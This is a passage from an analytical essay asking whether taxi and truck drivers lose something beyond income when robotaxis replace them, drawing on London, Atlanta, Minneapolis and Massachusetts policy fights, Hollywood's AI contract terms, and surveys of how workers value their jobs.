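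Phones could find the way across London long before any car could drive itself there, and Uber passengers accept drivers who haven't passed the Knowledge. The exam survives partly because a black-cab licence requires it. Its popularity is therefore weak evidence that people value knowing the streets for its own sake, since applicants may mainly want the licence. TfL's director of licensing recommends the career because "as your own boss, you choose where and when to work", the same independence that truckers complain of losing.

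Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying passengers in robotaxis in London at the start of September 2026, with a driver ready to take over (Associated Press, *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets*, 2026). Britain had opened a legal route to fully driverless taxis in May, but, as Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, the two companies licensed their cars as ordinary private hire vehicles, which must have a human driver. Kersley (2026), in *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year*, blames the delay to driverless taxis on technical trouble, infighting at TfL and a power struggle at City Hall. None of these reasons concerns whether the Knowledge is worth preserving. Someone who starts studying for it now will probably qualify in about 2029, and by then the cars may not need a driver.

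### Whether driving is a practice

Motor racing clearly counts as a practice in MacIntyre's sense, because it is complex and cooperative and its drivers keep trying to meet its standards of excellence. Commuting by car probably doesn't, because most people stop trying to drive better soon after they pass the test. The give-and-take that Crawford admires is a kind of cooperation, but strangers who let one another merge are trying to get home rather than to improve their driving.

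Among driving jobs, the London taxi trade is the best candidate for a practice in MacIntyre's sense. It has a body of knowledge, an examination that most applicants do not complete, and experienced people who can tell a good route from a mediocre one. It is less clear that cab drivers extend their trade's idea of what is worth doing, as painters and mathematicians do in their fields. A curator at the London Transport Museum told TfL that the vehicles had changed from horse-drawn to electric while the drivers' knowledge of the streets "remained a constant". He meant this as praise, but MacIntyre expects a practice to develop.

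Steering and braking look more like bricklaying, a skill within a larger activity. For a trucker, that activity is getting a load safely across the country, which includes packing it, planning around the weather and deciding when to stop. One trucker interviewed by Dubljević and colleagues complained about robots that load her trailer. She used to be able to go inside and arrange the load as she liked, and now she finds out about mistakes when she delivers. Truckers resent both the robots and the logging device, though neither steers the truck. This suggests that they mostly value the larger activity, and that an employer can reduce it to a task without automating any of the driving.

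Plough's *Work Worth Saving* (2026), an essay on which jobs to protect from machines, offers a quicker test. It adapts MacIntyre's internal goods into "craft goods", and suggests that a job offers them if one can imagine somebody doing the same activity as a hobby. Hairdressing passes and managing a mutual fund fails. Driving passes easily, since people spend their weekends and a good deal of money on it. But bricklaying, MacIntyre's example of something that is not a practice, also passes, since Winston Churchill did it for relaxation. The test also applies to activities rather than jobs, and although many people like a drive in the country, very few would pay to do a taxi driver's work.

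### Driving for pleasure, for pay and as care

Robotaxis take nothing directly from people who drive for pleasure. They can keep driving their own cars, just as people kept playing chess after computers surpassed them. *An application of means-end and extended self theories* (2020) drew on 54 interviews about autonomous cars. Interviewees expected to gain comfort and time for rest or friends, but feared losing the joy of driving. They could have both by taking robotaxis on weekdays and driving their own cars on Sundays.

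Crawford doubts that this arrangement would last. In *The Thinker*, he told the motorcycling magazine Cycle World that many of the hoped-for benefits of driverless cars depend on everybody using one, which would give governments and companies a reason to restrict people who still drive. If proposals to ban human driving succeeded, driving might survive as a hobby on private tracks. Horse riding survived the car in a similar way, though mainly for people who can afford a horse.

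A driver who loses her job to a robotaxi can still drive at weekends, but her driving no longer serves anyone else, and she loses regular contact with other people. The Uber and Lyft drivers often mentioned conversation. One thought it would be "soul-crushing" for passengers to get in and find a computer driving, though he may have overestimated how much they wanted to talk.

A third kind of value comes from looking after passengers. A school-bus driver may notice that a child is crying, or that no adult is waiting at a stop where one always is. Someone who drives disabled passengers may put more effort into getting them from the front door to the seat than into driving. Even a car that drives perfectly does none of this. *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (London Assembly Transport Committee, 2026) found that the robotaxis on trial could not take wheelchairs and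 that the operators planned to have no driver to help older or disabled passengers. The committee also heard no convincing plans for protecting a passenger during an assault or a medical emergency. The American drivers had raised the same worry, pointing out that a driver can step in or call the police when one passenger threatens another.

Most of this care has outcome value. The disabled passenger needs to reach her seat safely, and a ramp and a good mechanical arm might get her there. To that extent, the committee's objections are performance-based, and better vehicles would resolve them. Some of the value depends on a person, as when a child who finds school frightening sees the same friendly face every morning, but that person doesn't need to be driving. An attendant who didn't have to watch the road could look after thirty children much better than a driver can.

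The danger is that nobody will pay for the attendant. A driver's wage covers both driving and care, and the budget may never have listed the care separately. Once a machine does the driving, an operator who wants to save the whole wage has to treat the care as an extra.

Plough's essay uses the term "human goods" for the value of such relationships, to distinguish it from craft goods. Its main example is Cathy, who owns a driving school in rural Virginia and teaches teenagers, recent immigrants and adults with special needs. She loves the conversations and is proud that her pupils leave with more confidence as well as a licence. Robotaxis would threaten her work without replacing her, because people who never need to drive have less reason to take lessons.

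### People who would rather do it themselves

People who enjoy an activity sometimes refuse a machine that would make it easier, possibly because they want credit for the result. Leung, Paolacci and Puntoni tested this explanation in six studies, published in 2018 as *Man Versus Machine*. In the first, the only one about driving, they asked 2,431 Americans how strongly they agreed with statements such as "I am really into driving". Two to six months later, they followed up with 150 respondents who had chosen a new car and could drive a manual, and asked what kind of gearbox they had.

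Most of the cars (77%) were automatic. Each extra point on the seven-point scale of identification with driving was associated with about one-third higher odds of owning a manual (e^0.29 ≈ 1.34). The association remained after the researchers controlled for expertise and beliefs about which gearbox works better, but it was then only just statistically significant. This correlation doesn't show that identifying with driving leads people to choose a manual. They had probably bought most of the cars before either survey, and changing gears every day may make someone feel more like a driver.

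The experiments on other activities are better evidence about cause. In one, some people were asked to imagine that fishing was an important part of who they were. Of these, 45% chose a rod that hooks the fish automatically, compared with 61% of people who were not asked to imagine this. Participants generally expected the automatic rod to catch more fish, so doubts about its performance do not explain the difference. A statistical analysis suggested that the first group was more reluctant to use it because they wanted to take credit for the catch.

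Another experiment asked 200 people to imagine that they were keen cyclists buying a bicycle and were offered a free battery to help with the pedalling. When the bicycle was for commuting, 80% took the battery, compared with 57% when it was for weekend rides. This resembles the difference between the commuter and the marathon runner, but here the cyclist is the same kind of person in both cases. Someone who loves driving could therefore still be glad to take a robotaxi to work.

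People's reactions also depend on which part of the activity the machine takes over. People who imagined being proud amateur bakers were much less willing than others to borrow a machine that makes the whole loaf, but about as willing to borrow one that only kneads the dough. In the last study, students who identified strongly as cooks disliked a cooking machine when it was advertised as replacing their skill, but not when it was advertised as letting them use that skill.

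Nobody seems to have repeated the gearbox study directly, but later research on related questions has had similar findings. *Meaning of Manual Labor Impedes Consumer Adoption of Autonomous Products* (de Bellis, Johar and Poletti, 2023) found that people who get meaning from doing chores by hand are less likely to adopt products such as robot vacuum cleaners. According to a summary from Columbia Business School, these people were sceptical of products that take over a whole task but not of those that take over part of it. Reminding them that they could spend the time saved on other meaningful activities reduced their resistance. *This is not me!*, based on interviews with 353 licensed drivers in Singapore, identified anxiety about technology and the wish to express oneself through driving as two sources of resistance to autonomous vehicles.

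These studies are fairly good evidence that some people don't want a machine to do things they think of as their own, but they are much weaker evidence about taxis. All the participants in the 2018 experiments were consumers deciding about their own hobbies, not workers whose employers were deciding for them, and most were choosing imaginary products. A taxi passenger doesn't lose credit for the driving, because somebody else was already doing it.

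### Who should pay for a driver's satisfaction

Even if all of this is right, and many drivers get something from their work that they could not get elsewhere, it doesn't follow that passengers should pay more to preserve it. An actor may love a play that no one wants to see, but that doesn't oblige anyone to buy a ticket.

Economists would count the driver's satisfaction as a process benefit. Suppose a taxi driver gives 4,000 rides a year and would need £2,000 a year, on top of her lost earnings, to be as happy without the job as with it, which is 50p a ride. If a human driver costs 30p more per ride than a robotaxi, her satisfaction alone justifies the difference. If she costs £3 more, passengers are spending £12,000 a year to preserve something she values at £2,000, and she would rather have the money. The calculation leaves out injuries, which would count against her if robotaxis crash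 as much less often as Waymo's record suggests. It also assumes that she can put a price on her work, and a cabbie who spent years learning the Knowledge might find it insulting to be asked for one.

So the satisfaction counts for something, but perhaps not enough. Plough's essay resists this kind of calculation when it says that good work should be preserved "at all costs", but it doesn't say whether taxi passengers should bear those costs. Elsewhere it is more careful, rejecting "work universalism", the belief that all work has some merit whatever it achieves. It also defends jobs that people do only for the sake of life outside them, provided that the wages and conditions make such a life possible. For a driver with a job of that kind, a decent income matters more than the driving itself.

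The same reply applies to artists. An illustrator's pleasure in drawing is no more a reason for a magazine to hire her than a cab driver's pleasure in knowing the back streets is a reason for a passenger to hail him. Anyone who wants to protect the illustrator but not the driver has to show that she gets much more from her work than he does, or that her readers or society lose something when a machine replaces her.

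## The view that what matters is lost income

A cab driver and an illustrator who have both lost their work to a machine might find the comparison between driving and art irrelevant, because they both need next month's rent. On this view, drivers and artists both object to automation because it takes away their living, and philosophical talk about the value of making things distracts from that. The distraction can do harm, because people who believe that driving is worth only its result may conclude that a driver who loses her job has lost little. Praise for the creative process also does nothing to replace an illustrator's income.

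If lost income is what matters, workers who oppose machines would mostly ask for money or jobs, and would stop objecting once their income was safe. The second prediction is hard to test because hardly anyone has offered drivers or artists that security. The first is easier to check because both groups have made detailed demands since 2023.

### Atlanta's drivers and the robotaxi fee

Waymo began carrying passengers in Atlanta in June 2025, and riders there can book its cars through Uber. In August 2026 the Atlanta Rideshare Drivers Union said drivers had reported lower pay, longer waits and fewer fares since then (Landymore, 2026, *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay*). The union proposed a fee of 50 cents to $1 per robotaxi ride to pay for job training and other help for drivers who need new work. It also wanted to stop robotaxis from picking people up at the airport,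 where drivers have long been able to count on finding passengers. Both were still proposals at the end of August.

The union may be right about pay, but its evidence is weak. Its representative, Liza Ramsey, said the union had no hard data and relied on complaints and on screenshots of earnings from a group chat. Drivers are probably more likely to post a screenshot after a bad week. Pay can also fall because more people have started driving, or because Uber keeps more of each fare.

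Waymo's cars drove about 5.4 million miles in Atlanta in fourteen months. If each ride took ten miles of driving, including miles without a passenger, that makes 540,000 rides, or about 460,000 a year. About 115 drivers, each giving 4,000 rides a year, would match that. Ten miles is a guess, but an effect of this size would be hard to see in the average pay of a large city's drivers. Those who work the busiest neighbourhoods might still notice it. Uber's trip records could settle the matter by showing what the same drivers earned per hour before and after June 2025, in places that Waymo serves and places it does not.

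The fee would not replace much income either. If robotaxis took all 4,000 of a driver's rides, those rides would bring the fund $2,000 to $4,000 a year, which might pay for a training course but is not enough to live on.

### Minneapolis and the human monitor

In September 2026, members of the Minneapolis City Council proposed requiring a "human monitor" behind the wheel of every robotaxi. The rule would take effect in October 2027 and require companies to pay monitors at least the minimum wage, according to MPR News' *As Waymo test-driving continues, Minneapolis considers autonomous vehicle restrictions* (2026). The sponsors also cited safety, but Hughes (2026), in *Minneapolis Proposes Requiring A Human Behind The Wheel In Waymos*, judged that they cared more about drivers' jobs.

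Said Mohamed, who drives for Uber and Lyft, told MPR News that many drivers had "invested their entire life in this industry" to provide for their families. Council member Jamal Osman argued that drivers spend their wages in the city, while money spent on Waymo goes back to Silicon Valley. But Uber's share of each fare also goes to California, and if robotaxis were cheaper, passengers could spend what they saved in Minneapolis.

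Waymo called the ordinance a de facto ban and pointed out that robotaxis give people who cannot drive another way to travel. MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday* (2026) reports that Mayor Jacob Frey's spokesperson called it "a back door ban" that would tempt the state to overrule the city. Frey wanted the state to write the rules, but legislators had tried that spring and failed to agree.

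The council passed the ordinance on 1 October. Frey explained his veto on television the next day (Longworth, 2026, *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto*). CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance* reports that two weeks later seven members voted to override him, two short of the nine needed, and five voted against. The supporters promised to try again (MPR News, 2026, *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules*). Waymo was still only testing its cars in the city, with people behind the wheel. Neighbouring St. Paul ordered a study of possible rules, including protections for workers.

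A monitor would earn a wage but do very little driving, so it would be odd for drivers to ask for such a job if they mainly valued driving. The ordinance is therefore fairly good evidence for the lost-income view. It would be better evidence if everyone had expected robotaxis to come anyway. If Waymo and Frey were right that the rule amounted to a ban, drivers would have kept driving as before, and some supporters may have hoped for that.

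For a driver, the minimum wage might not have been a pay cut. James Parrott and Michael Reich, economists who studied drivers' earnings for Minnesota's labour department in 2024, found from ride-hailing companies' trip records that the median driver in the Twin Cities made $13.63 an hour in 2022 after expenses, less than Minneapolis's minimum wage at the time. The state has since set minimum rates for drivers. The study can't show how robotaxis affect earnings, because none were carrying passengers there. It does show that screenshots of fares are a poor guide to income, because drivers pay for their own cars and fuel.

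### Uber's alliance with the unions

Uber spent much of its history fighting unions. In 2025, it and Lyft dropped their opposition to a California bill that gave drivers bargaining rights, in a deal that also reduced the insurance the companies had to carry, according to Bloomberg Government's *Uber, Lyft Drop Opposition to California Driver Union Bill*. By 2026, Uber was lobbying alongside some of its old opponents to slow down robotaxis in New Jersey and Washington, D.C., according to *Uber tries to slow driverless cars by siding with union* (Sellers, 2026), which draws on Financial Times reporting.

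Uber wants every company that offers robotaxis to run a "hybrid network" that includes human drivers. Its lobbyists proposed that people should drive at least 85% of each operator's rides in New Jersey during a three-year pilot, or nearly six rides for every driverless one. Waymo replied that such rules are unnecessary because its cars already share cities with human-driven services. As of September, the rules were still proposals.

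Unlike the Minneapolis monitor, the rule would keep people driving. But it would also suit Uber, which earns no commission when passengers book a Waymo through Waymo's own app. Uber has put more than $10 billion into vehicles and stakes in self-driving companies, and in Atlanta it finds passengers for the self-driving cars that drivers blame for their lower pay. A former executive told the Financial Times, "For AVs to scale, drivers have to lose." Manny Pastreich, president of the service workers' union 32BJ SEIU, said the joint pressure had helped to delay robotaxis, but he was not counting on Uber's support to last, which seems wise given its investments.

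In New York State, Governor Kathy Hochul dropped a plan to allow robotaxi tests outside New York City after taxi drivers and labour groups opposed it, according to Newsday. The Independent Drivers Guild, which Uber supports, called the robotaxi industry a threat to safety and livelihoods and backs a statewide ban, according to Streetsblog.

### The provision that Massachusetts dropped

In April and May 2026, Eric Paley, the economic development secretary of Massachusetts, met labour leaders to discuss letting companies such as Waymo run driverless cars in the state. The leaders objected that the plan could eliminate union jobs and spread to trucks and public transport, according to *Maura Healey drops driverless-car plan after labor pushback* (Bennett, 2026). Governor Maura Healey's administration left the plan out of its economic development bill, and neither chamber of the legislature added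 it.

The story became public only at the end of November. Wilkins (2026), in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*, gives much of the credit to the App Drivers Union, which represents more than 70,000 people. The state had certified it that May as the country's first union of ride-hail drivers, according to *Governor Healey, Labor Leaders Celebrate Establishment of First Rideshare Drivers’ Union* (Massachusetts Governor's Office, 2026). Mark Fagan, who teaches at Harvard's Kennedy School, said that unions are "a pretty substantial voting bloc". Paley said he would keep talking to all sides, and Healey could still bring the idea back.

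The larger unions had been campaigning since at least 2025. Revere Journal's *Mass. Teamsters push bill to require human control in driverless cars* (2025) reports that the Teamsters, who represent truck and delivery drivers, backed a bill to require a human operator in every autonomous vehicle. Bloomberg Government's *Boston Weighs Curbs on Driverless Taxis in Threat to Waymo* (2025) reports that Boston councillors proposed a similar rule for the city, along with a study of how robotaxis would affect drivers' employment. In October 2026, drivers' unions rallied again in Cambridge.

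Darlene Lombos, who leads the Greater Boston Labor Council, said that driverless vehicles would displace 70,000 app drivers and tens of thousands of Teamsters. She also said that "the tech is not there", according to Worcester Business Journal's *Union pushes back against bill blocking municipalities from banning autonomous cars*. The 70,000 figure is roughly the number of people who drive for the apps, not a forecast of how many will lose that work. Her two objections are in tension, because the technology would presumably have to work to displace all those drivers. Better technology would answer the objection that the vehicles don't perform safely enough, but it would make the objection about lost income more serious.

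MASSterList reports the usual reply that robotaxi fleets will eliminate some jobs but create others. Senator Ed Markey says Waymo admitted using people in the Philippines to guide its cars, so the new jobs may not be in Massachusetts.

Some of the opposition in Boston went beyond income. Councillor Julia Mejia complained that robotaxis let people "choose to not support humans", and objected when Waymo called its software a driver, according to Understanding AI's *Unions want to ban driverless taxis*. But she also talked about the effect on drivers, and her colleague Enrique Pepén said his main concern was the loss of "jobs and livelihoods".

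The drivers seem to raise this objection even to changes that wouldn't replace them or take anything away from the craft of driving, such as a switch to electric cars. *'This affects our income'* (Adame, 2026) reports that in June 2026 they opposed a Massachusetts rule on electric cars, which would have applied to drivers who lease through the companies, because it would affect their income.

### What Hollywood's unions won

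Hollywood's writers struck for 148 days in 2023 and its actors for 118, partly over AI. Their unions, the Writers Guild of America and SAG-AFTRA, could bargain directly with the studios, while most American drivers have had to ask politicians for help. The contracts that ended the strikes ran until May and June 2026. Video game performers, whom SAG-AFTRA also represents, struck in 2024 and won AI terms in 2025.

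| Contract | Term | What it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| Writers, 2023 | Studios could not count AI text as source material | Credit, and the pay that depends on it |
| Writers, 2023 | Studios had to tell writers if material they handed over came from AI | Credit and pay |
| Writers, 2023 | Studios could not require writers to use AI | The activity |
| Actors, 2023 | Studios needed consent to make and use an actor's digital replica | Control over one's likeness and work |
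| Actors, 2023 | Studios had to pay for the days a replica saved | Pay |
| Actors, 2023 | Replicas could not make up the required number of background actors | Jobs |
| Video game performers, 2025 | Performers can suspend consent to new replica material during a strike | Bargaining power |

Most of the terms protect pay, even those about something else. Suppose a studio had a model write a rough screenplay and then hired a writer to fix it. If the model's draft counted as source material, the studio could pay her the lower rewrite fee and give her a lesser credit. Credits also affect residuals, the payments writers receive when a film or programme is shown again. The 2023 contract required the studio to treat her as if the draft did not exist.

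The contract was less strict about the writing itself. A writer could use AI if the studio agreed and still collect her fee, or she could refuse to use it because she loved working out every line. The guild let each writer decide how much the process mattered to her, and concentrated on making sure she got paid either way.

The actors' replica rule closely resembles the test of whether drivers would give up driving if they could keep the fares. If a studio used a replica to put an actor into a scene she never filmed, it had to pay her for the days filming would have taken, so she was paid without acting. If income were all that mattered to actors, this clause would have been enough. The union also insisted on consent, which shows that actors wanted control as well as money. It doesn't prove that they value acting for itself, since an actor might refuse because a bad replica could damage her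 reputation or because cheap replicas could reduce her later work.

None of these contracts banned the technology, and none said that acting or writing is worth doing for its own sake. Performers may still believe it is, but unions bargain over pay and conditions, and it's much easier to write a clause about a day's wages than about the pleasure of playing Hamlet. Drivers may also value their work for its own sake, but they have a better chance of persuading a city council by talking about lost wages than about the joy of knowing the back streets.

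### Process benefits and the price of losing a job

The American economist F. Thomas Juster found a way to measure that pleasure. In *Preferences for Work and Leisure* (1985), he separated this process benefit from what people get from the pay or the product. When researchers asked Americans to rate activities from 0 to 10, respondents rated their jobs above watching television and put cleaning the house near the bottom. Yet textbook economics has mostly treated work as something people dislike and do only for the wage, as Susskind points out in *Work and meaning in the age of AI* (2023).

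A process benefit can also be negative. To be no worse off without a job, a worker needs her lost pay plus the value she places on doing the work:

compensation = pay + process benefit

Imagine two people who each earn $45,000. The first dislikes his work and would pay $5,000 a year to avoid it if he could keep his pay. The second values hers at $15,000 a year, apart from her pay. They would need:

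$45,000 − $5,000 = $40,000

$45,000 + $15,000 = $60,000

A cheque for $45,000 would leave the first worker $5,000 better off and the second $15,000 worse off. The lost-income view is therefore nearly right about him but misses a quarter of what she needs. Either of them could be the taxi driver. For example, he might compose hold music while she drives a cab in London.

Pay can also be a misleading guide to what somebody loses. Adam Smith observed that jobs can pay less because they are pleasant or more because they are unpleasant, and economists now call these wage differences compensating differentials. An illustrator who earns $30,000 a year after turning down an office job at $45,000 has shown that drawing instead of doing that job is worth at least $15,000 a year to her. A scheme that replaces only earnings would give her less than the office worker, although she may have lost more.

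The sum compares working with whatever the person would do instead, so the second worker's $15,000 would shrink if she found something she liked almost as much, and grow if she had nothing to do all day. That figure also depends on how the question is asked. She might pay only $5,000 out of her wages to keep the work but refuse $15,000 to give it up, and neither answer is obviously the true value. A driver's pay must be counted after subtracting fuel, insurance and wear on the car. The sum also leaves out health cover and a pension, which would increase it.

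The sum also covers only one worker for one year. It excludes the losses of readers who wanted a human author and passengers who wanted a driver's help, and it leaves open who will pay. At $1 a ride, Atlanta's proposed fee would compensate even the first worker only if robotaxis gave 40,000 rides a year, ten times as many as a busy driver gives.

### Whether replacing income replaces meaning

Susskind separates two problems that a society would face if machines left too little work for everyone. The economic problem is how to give people an income, which most now get from a job. The meaning problem is how to give them whatever purpose and direction they got from work. A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, could solve the economic problem while leaving the meaning problem unaddressed. A job guarantee, under which the state offers work to anyone who needs it, is meant to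 solve both.

There is evidence that people who lose their jobs lose more than income. In the 1930s, Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose flax mill had closed. By 1932 three-quarters of its families had nobody in work. People had far more free time, but they borrowed fewer library books, dropped out of political parties and walked more slowly. Later studies have found that unemployment makes people substantially less satisfied with life, even after allowing for the fall in their income. The economist Daron Acemoglu doubts that any amount of redistribution could give people the purpose they get from good jobs.

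Susskind himself thinks the link between work and meaning is much looser than this. In a survey of 17 rich countries, only 25% of people mentioned their occupation when asked what gives their life meaning. Almost 40% of British workers think their job makes no meaningful contribution to the world. People also find meaning in unpaid activities such as hobbies, volunteering and looking after relatives. Even people whose work gives their lives meaning might be able to find it elsewhere. He also notes that evidence about unemployment comes from societies built around work, and may not apply to one in which most adults no longer have jobs.

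*Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2014) found that unemployed people in Germany became more satisfied with life when they retired. They still had no job, but nobody expected them to have one. Part of the misery of unemployment therefore seems to come from failing to do what other people expect, rather than from missing the work.

So paid work may be a poor source of meaning, especially when somebody has created the job to provide it. The Minneapolis ordinance, for example, would have given the monitor a wage and somewhere to be each morning, but she would have spent the day watching a machine do what she used to do. If the machine was as safe as Waymo claims, passengers might not need her at all. A basic income would at least leave her free to coach a football team. But Marienthal's mill workers had plenty of free time and mostly did not fill it with projects, though they were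 also very poor.

Many liberal philosophers think the state should not set out to promote one way of life over another. This principle allows a council to protect drivers so that they can pay their rent, but not to protect painters alone because it considers painting a more meaningful way to live. Susskind doubts that states can remain neutral for long, because a job guarantee treats work as better than leisure and a basic income does the reverse. The lost-income view has a political advantage, since people who disagree about the value of art can still agree that somebody who loses her wage needs another.

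This view explains much less about the reactions of people whose income is safe. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture did not take away Dana Moshkovitz's job, and Lee Sedol could have kept earning a living at Go. The people who turned down an automatic fishing rod had no wages at stake, and presumably few of the viewers who hated Google's advertisement wrote fan letters for money.

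## Whether drivers get less from their work than artists do

Lee Sedol and Dana Moshkovitz could tell the world what they had lost to a machine besides money, while taxi drivers mostly appear in the debate as people who need the fares. Critics of the usual contrast explain this by pointing out that the people who write about automation are mainly philosophers, journalists, economists and novelists. These writers know how it feels to get a paragraph or a proof right, but they know paid driving as passengers, who see only the result. Even if driving and writing were equally rewarding, they would probably conclude that writing was special.

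The argument that the contrast reflects social class has some support. Rushkoff, who thinks most Uber drivers would rather be making music, is himself a writer. None of the nine American drivers interviewed for *Moral and social ramifications of autonomous vehicles* agreed with the experts who called their jobs unsatisfying. The jobs that the public most wants to protect from machines also tend to pay better. The critics can also cite MacIntyre, who holds that people who have never taken part in a practice are poor judges of its internal goods. If that is true of chess, it is presumably true of long-haul trucking, so a professor who has never hauled freight is poorly placed to say that the work offers only a wage.

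Most professors drive, and some have had dull jobs. Biased people can also hold true beliefs. But the bias is a good reason to look for evidence from drivers and artists themselves.

Scholars have made this kind of assumption before. Schneider (2025), in *Meaningful Work in Historical Perspective*, finds that economic historians have studied wages, hours and accidents but entirely neglected whether people in the past wanted anything from the work itself. They treat even skill mainly as a way to earn more or rise in status. Labour historians, by contrast, describe skilled workers in the nineteenth century taking industrial action to protect their crafts, and textile workers in the Industrial Revolution reporting that they felt competent at what they did. They also describe workers in the early twentieth century striking against employers' growing control, and some quitting because their jobs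 were monotonous.

The strikes are ambiguous evidence that workers valued the work itself. A craft soon pays less once anyone can do it, so workers who defended their skills were also defending their wages. The fact that some workers quit out of boredom is stronger evidence. Schneider notes that employers sometimes offered higher pay to make up for such conditions, but that this did not satisfy everyone.

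Alfred Marshall, one of the founders of modern economics, thought the desire for excellence extended from Newton and Stradivarius to ordinary workers. In a passage that Bryce (2018) quotes in *Finding meaning through work*, he describes a fisherman who "delights in handling his craft well" even when nobody is watching and there is no need to hurry. The craft is a boat, so the fisherman's pleasure is much like a driver's. Surveys would be needed to find out how many drivers feel it.

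### What workers say matters to them

*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Respondents with jobs rated how important things such as pay, a sense of purpose and recognition from others were to their working lives. Jacobs combined eight of these ratings into scores for four profiles and assigned each worker to the profile on which they scored highest.

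| Profile | What the worker rates highest | Share of workers |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | Purpose, learning, contributing to society | 33% |
| Transactional | Pay and benefits | 26% |
| Community | Belonging, meeting people | 23% |
| Status-driven | Status and recognition | 17% |

Jacobs found that the transactional profile was not much more common among manual workers than among others, which is evidence against writers' claim that manual workers mostly work for the money. The intrinsic profile fitted 38% of professionals, 34% of managers, 33% of craft workers and 31% of service and sales workers. It fitted 32% of people on low incomes and 34% of those on high incomes. Country made much more difference than class. The transactional profile fitted 38% of American workers but only 19% of Danish workers.

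Google DeepMind supported the survey, and Jacobs works there as well as at Oxford. An AI company has an interest in how people think about losing their jobs to AI, but Jacobs's conclusion doesn't obviously serve that interest. He argues that a basic income might not compensate workers for what they lose.

A more serious problem is that the survey asked workers what they consider important, not what their jobs give them. A driver might rate a sense of purpose as very important because his job gives him none. The even spread of profiles is therefore good evidence that manual workers want as much from work as professionals do, but weak evidence that they get it. The intrinsic profile also combines fulfilment and learning, which come from doing the work, with a contribution to society, which is mostly an outcome that a machine could supply.

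The profiles also depend on how Jacobs broke ties. About a third of the classified workers gave their top score to more than one category, and he assigned them to whichever category fewer people rate that highly. Someone who gave full marks to both pay and purpose therefore counted as intrinsic. This may make the transactional group look smaller, although the results were similar without the rule.

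Jacobs also asked workers what guaranteed income would persuade them to quit. The offers rose in steps from 60% to 120% of current salary, and workers would keep benefits such as health care and pensions. About 75% would leave for their full salary or less, and 20% refused even 120%. The refusal rate was 21% among white-collar workers and 17% among manual and service workers. Part of this small gap may come from the Indian sample, which was mostly white-collar and had the highest refusal rate of the four countries, at 29%.

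If these answers show the compensation workers would need for losing their jobs, then most people's process benefit is negative, since they would quit for less than they earn. But the offer was for leaving a particular job, and people could find another. Among status-driven workers, 55% said that if they lost their job and had a basic income, they would look for more paid work or start a business. People who would quit for a small amount may just want a different employer. The question was also hypothetical.

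One of Jacobs's less prominent results is some evidence that class makes a difference. Among professionals, technicians and managers, people with the intrinsic profile demanded clearly more money to leave their jobs than transactional workers did. Among manual and elementary workers, the difference was small and not statistically significant. This may be because manual workers want meaning as often as professionals but find less of it in their present jobs. It could also be because the manual groups were smaller, which makes a real difference harder to detect.

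The survey cannot be used to compare drivers with artists because it sorts people into nine broad occupational groups. Taxi and truck drivers share a group with factory machine operators, and painters and composers share one with doctors and engineers.

### Which tasks workers would hand to a machine

Artists do stand out in a direct survey of workers' views on automation. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,500 workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks. Workers rated how much they would want an AI system to do a task for them if it could do it completely, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely"). Before answering, they considered how much they enjoyed the task and whether automating it might threaten their job.

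The average rating was above 3 for 46.1% of all tasks, but for only 17.1% of those in arts, design and media. Many workers in these fields still wanted help with the tedious parts of their work. One hoped that AI would make the workflow less repetitive but added, "No content creation." Editing was the only occupation in the study whose workers mostly wanted human involvement to remain essential.

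This fits the claim that artists value the activity itself, but enjoyment is only part of the explanation. Across all the tasks, the rank correlation between enjoying a task and wanting to automate it was −0.28. Squaring this gives 0.08, so enjoyment accounts for about 8% of the variation in how tasks ranked. Worry about losing one's job correlated nearly as strongly, at −0.22. Illustrators also had reasons to answer "not at all" whether or not they liked drawing. By early 2025, when the researchers collected their data, image generators were already competing with illustrators, and many artists resented the companies that had trained these models on their work.

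The study also covers only tasks that an AI agent could do on a computer, which leaves out physical work such as driving. A trucker might feel about steering as an illustrator feels about drawing, or might be glad to give it up, and these results don't show which is more likely.

Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, asked a related question, whether the tasks AI is likely to affect are the ones workers find meaningful. They had 202 workers rate 171 tasks on qualities such as freedom, happiness and contact with other people. They then had GPT-4o rate 10,131 tasks while playing the part of a worker in each occupation. They used an index based on patents to judge which tasks AI was likely to affect.

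Ranjit and colleagues found signs that AI could take over the interesting parts of work and leave people the routine ones, the opposite of what is usually expected. The tasks most open to AI scored higher on creativity, happiness and freedom, while those least open to it depended more on emotional awareness, relationships and meeting people in person. If this is right, artists could keep their jobs but lose much of what they value in them. For example, an art director whose software proposes the first layout has less of the work that drew her to the job.

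The source of the ratings matters a great deal for the class argument, because most came from a language model, GPT-4o. It learned how jobs feel largely from what people have written about them, and a disproportionate number of those people write for a living. If they undervalue manual and routine work, the model's ratings probably do too. The human ratings covered 12 sectors of the economy and the model's covered 19, so at least seven sectors had no workers' ratings to check the model's against.

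The researchers repeated the analysis using only the ratings given by human workers. The pattern held for six of the seven qualities that had distinguished the two sets of tasks, but not for creativity, the quality of most interest to artists. Like Shao and colleagues, the researchers restricted this comparison to work done on a computer. Their sectors include transport, but its tasks are ones such as recording traffic delays and counting vehicles.

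### Meaning, enjoyment and usefulness by occupation

National surveys include drivers, but usually group them with many other workers. Tenaglia (2022), in *Subjective wellbeing in different occupations in UK 2012-2022*, compared nine groups of British workers. Managers were the most satisfied with their lives, and people in caring and leisure jobs felt most strongly that the things they did were worthwhile. Workers in elementary occupations, such as cleaners, were more than twice as likely as professionals to give a low score when rating how worthwhile the things they did were. British statisticians class drivers with plant and machine operatives, who were among the least anxious, and artists with police officers and technicians.

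Averages for groups this broad are a poor guide to any one job. Tenaglia found that happiness varied more within the groups than between them. The What Works Centre for Wellbeing's *What's wellbeing like in different jobs?* (2016) used 90 groups, enough to separate road drivers from people in artistic and literary work. But the British questions are about life as a whole, so the answers of lorry drivers and illustrators alike depend on things such as marriage and mortgages as well as work.

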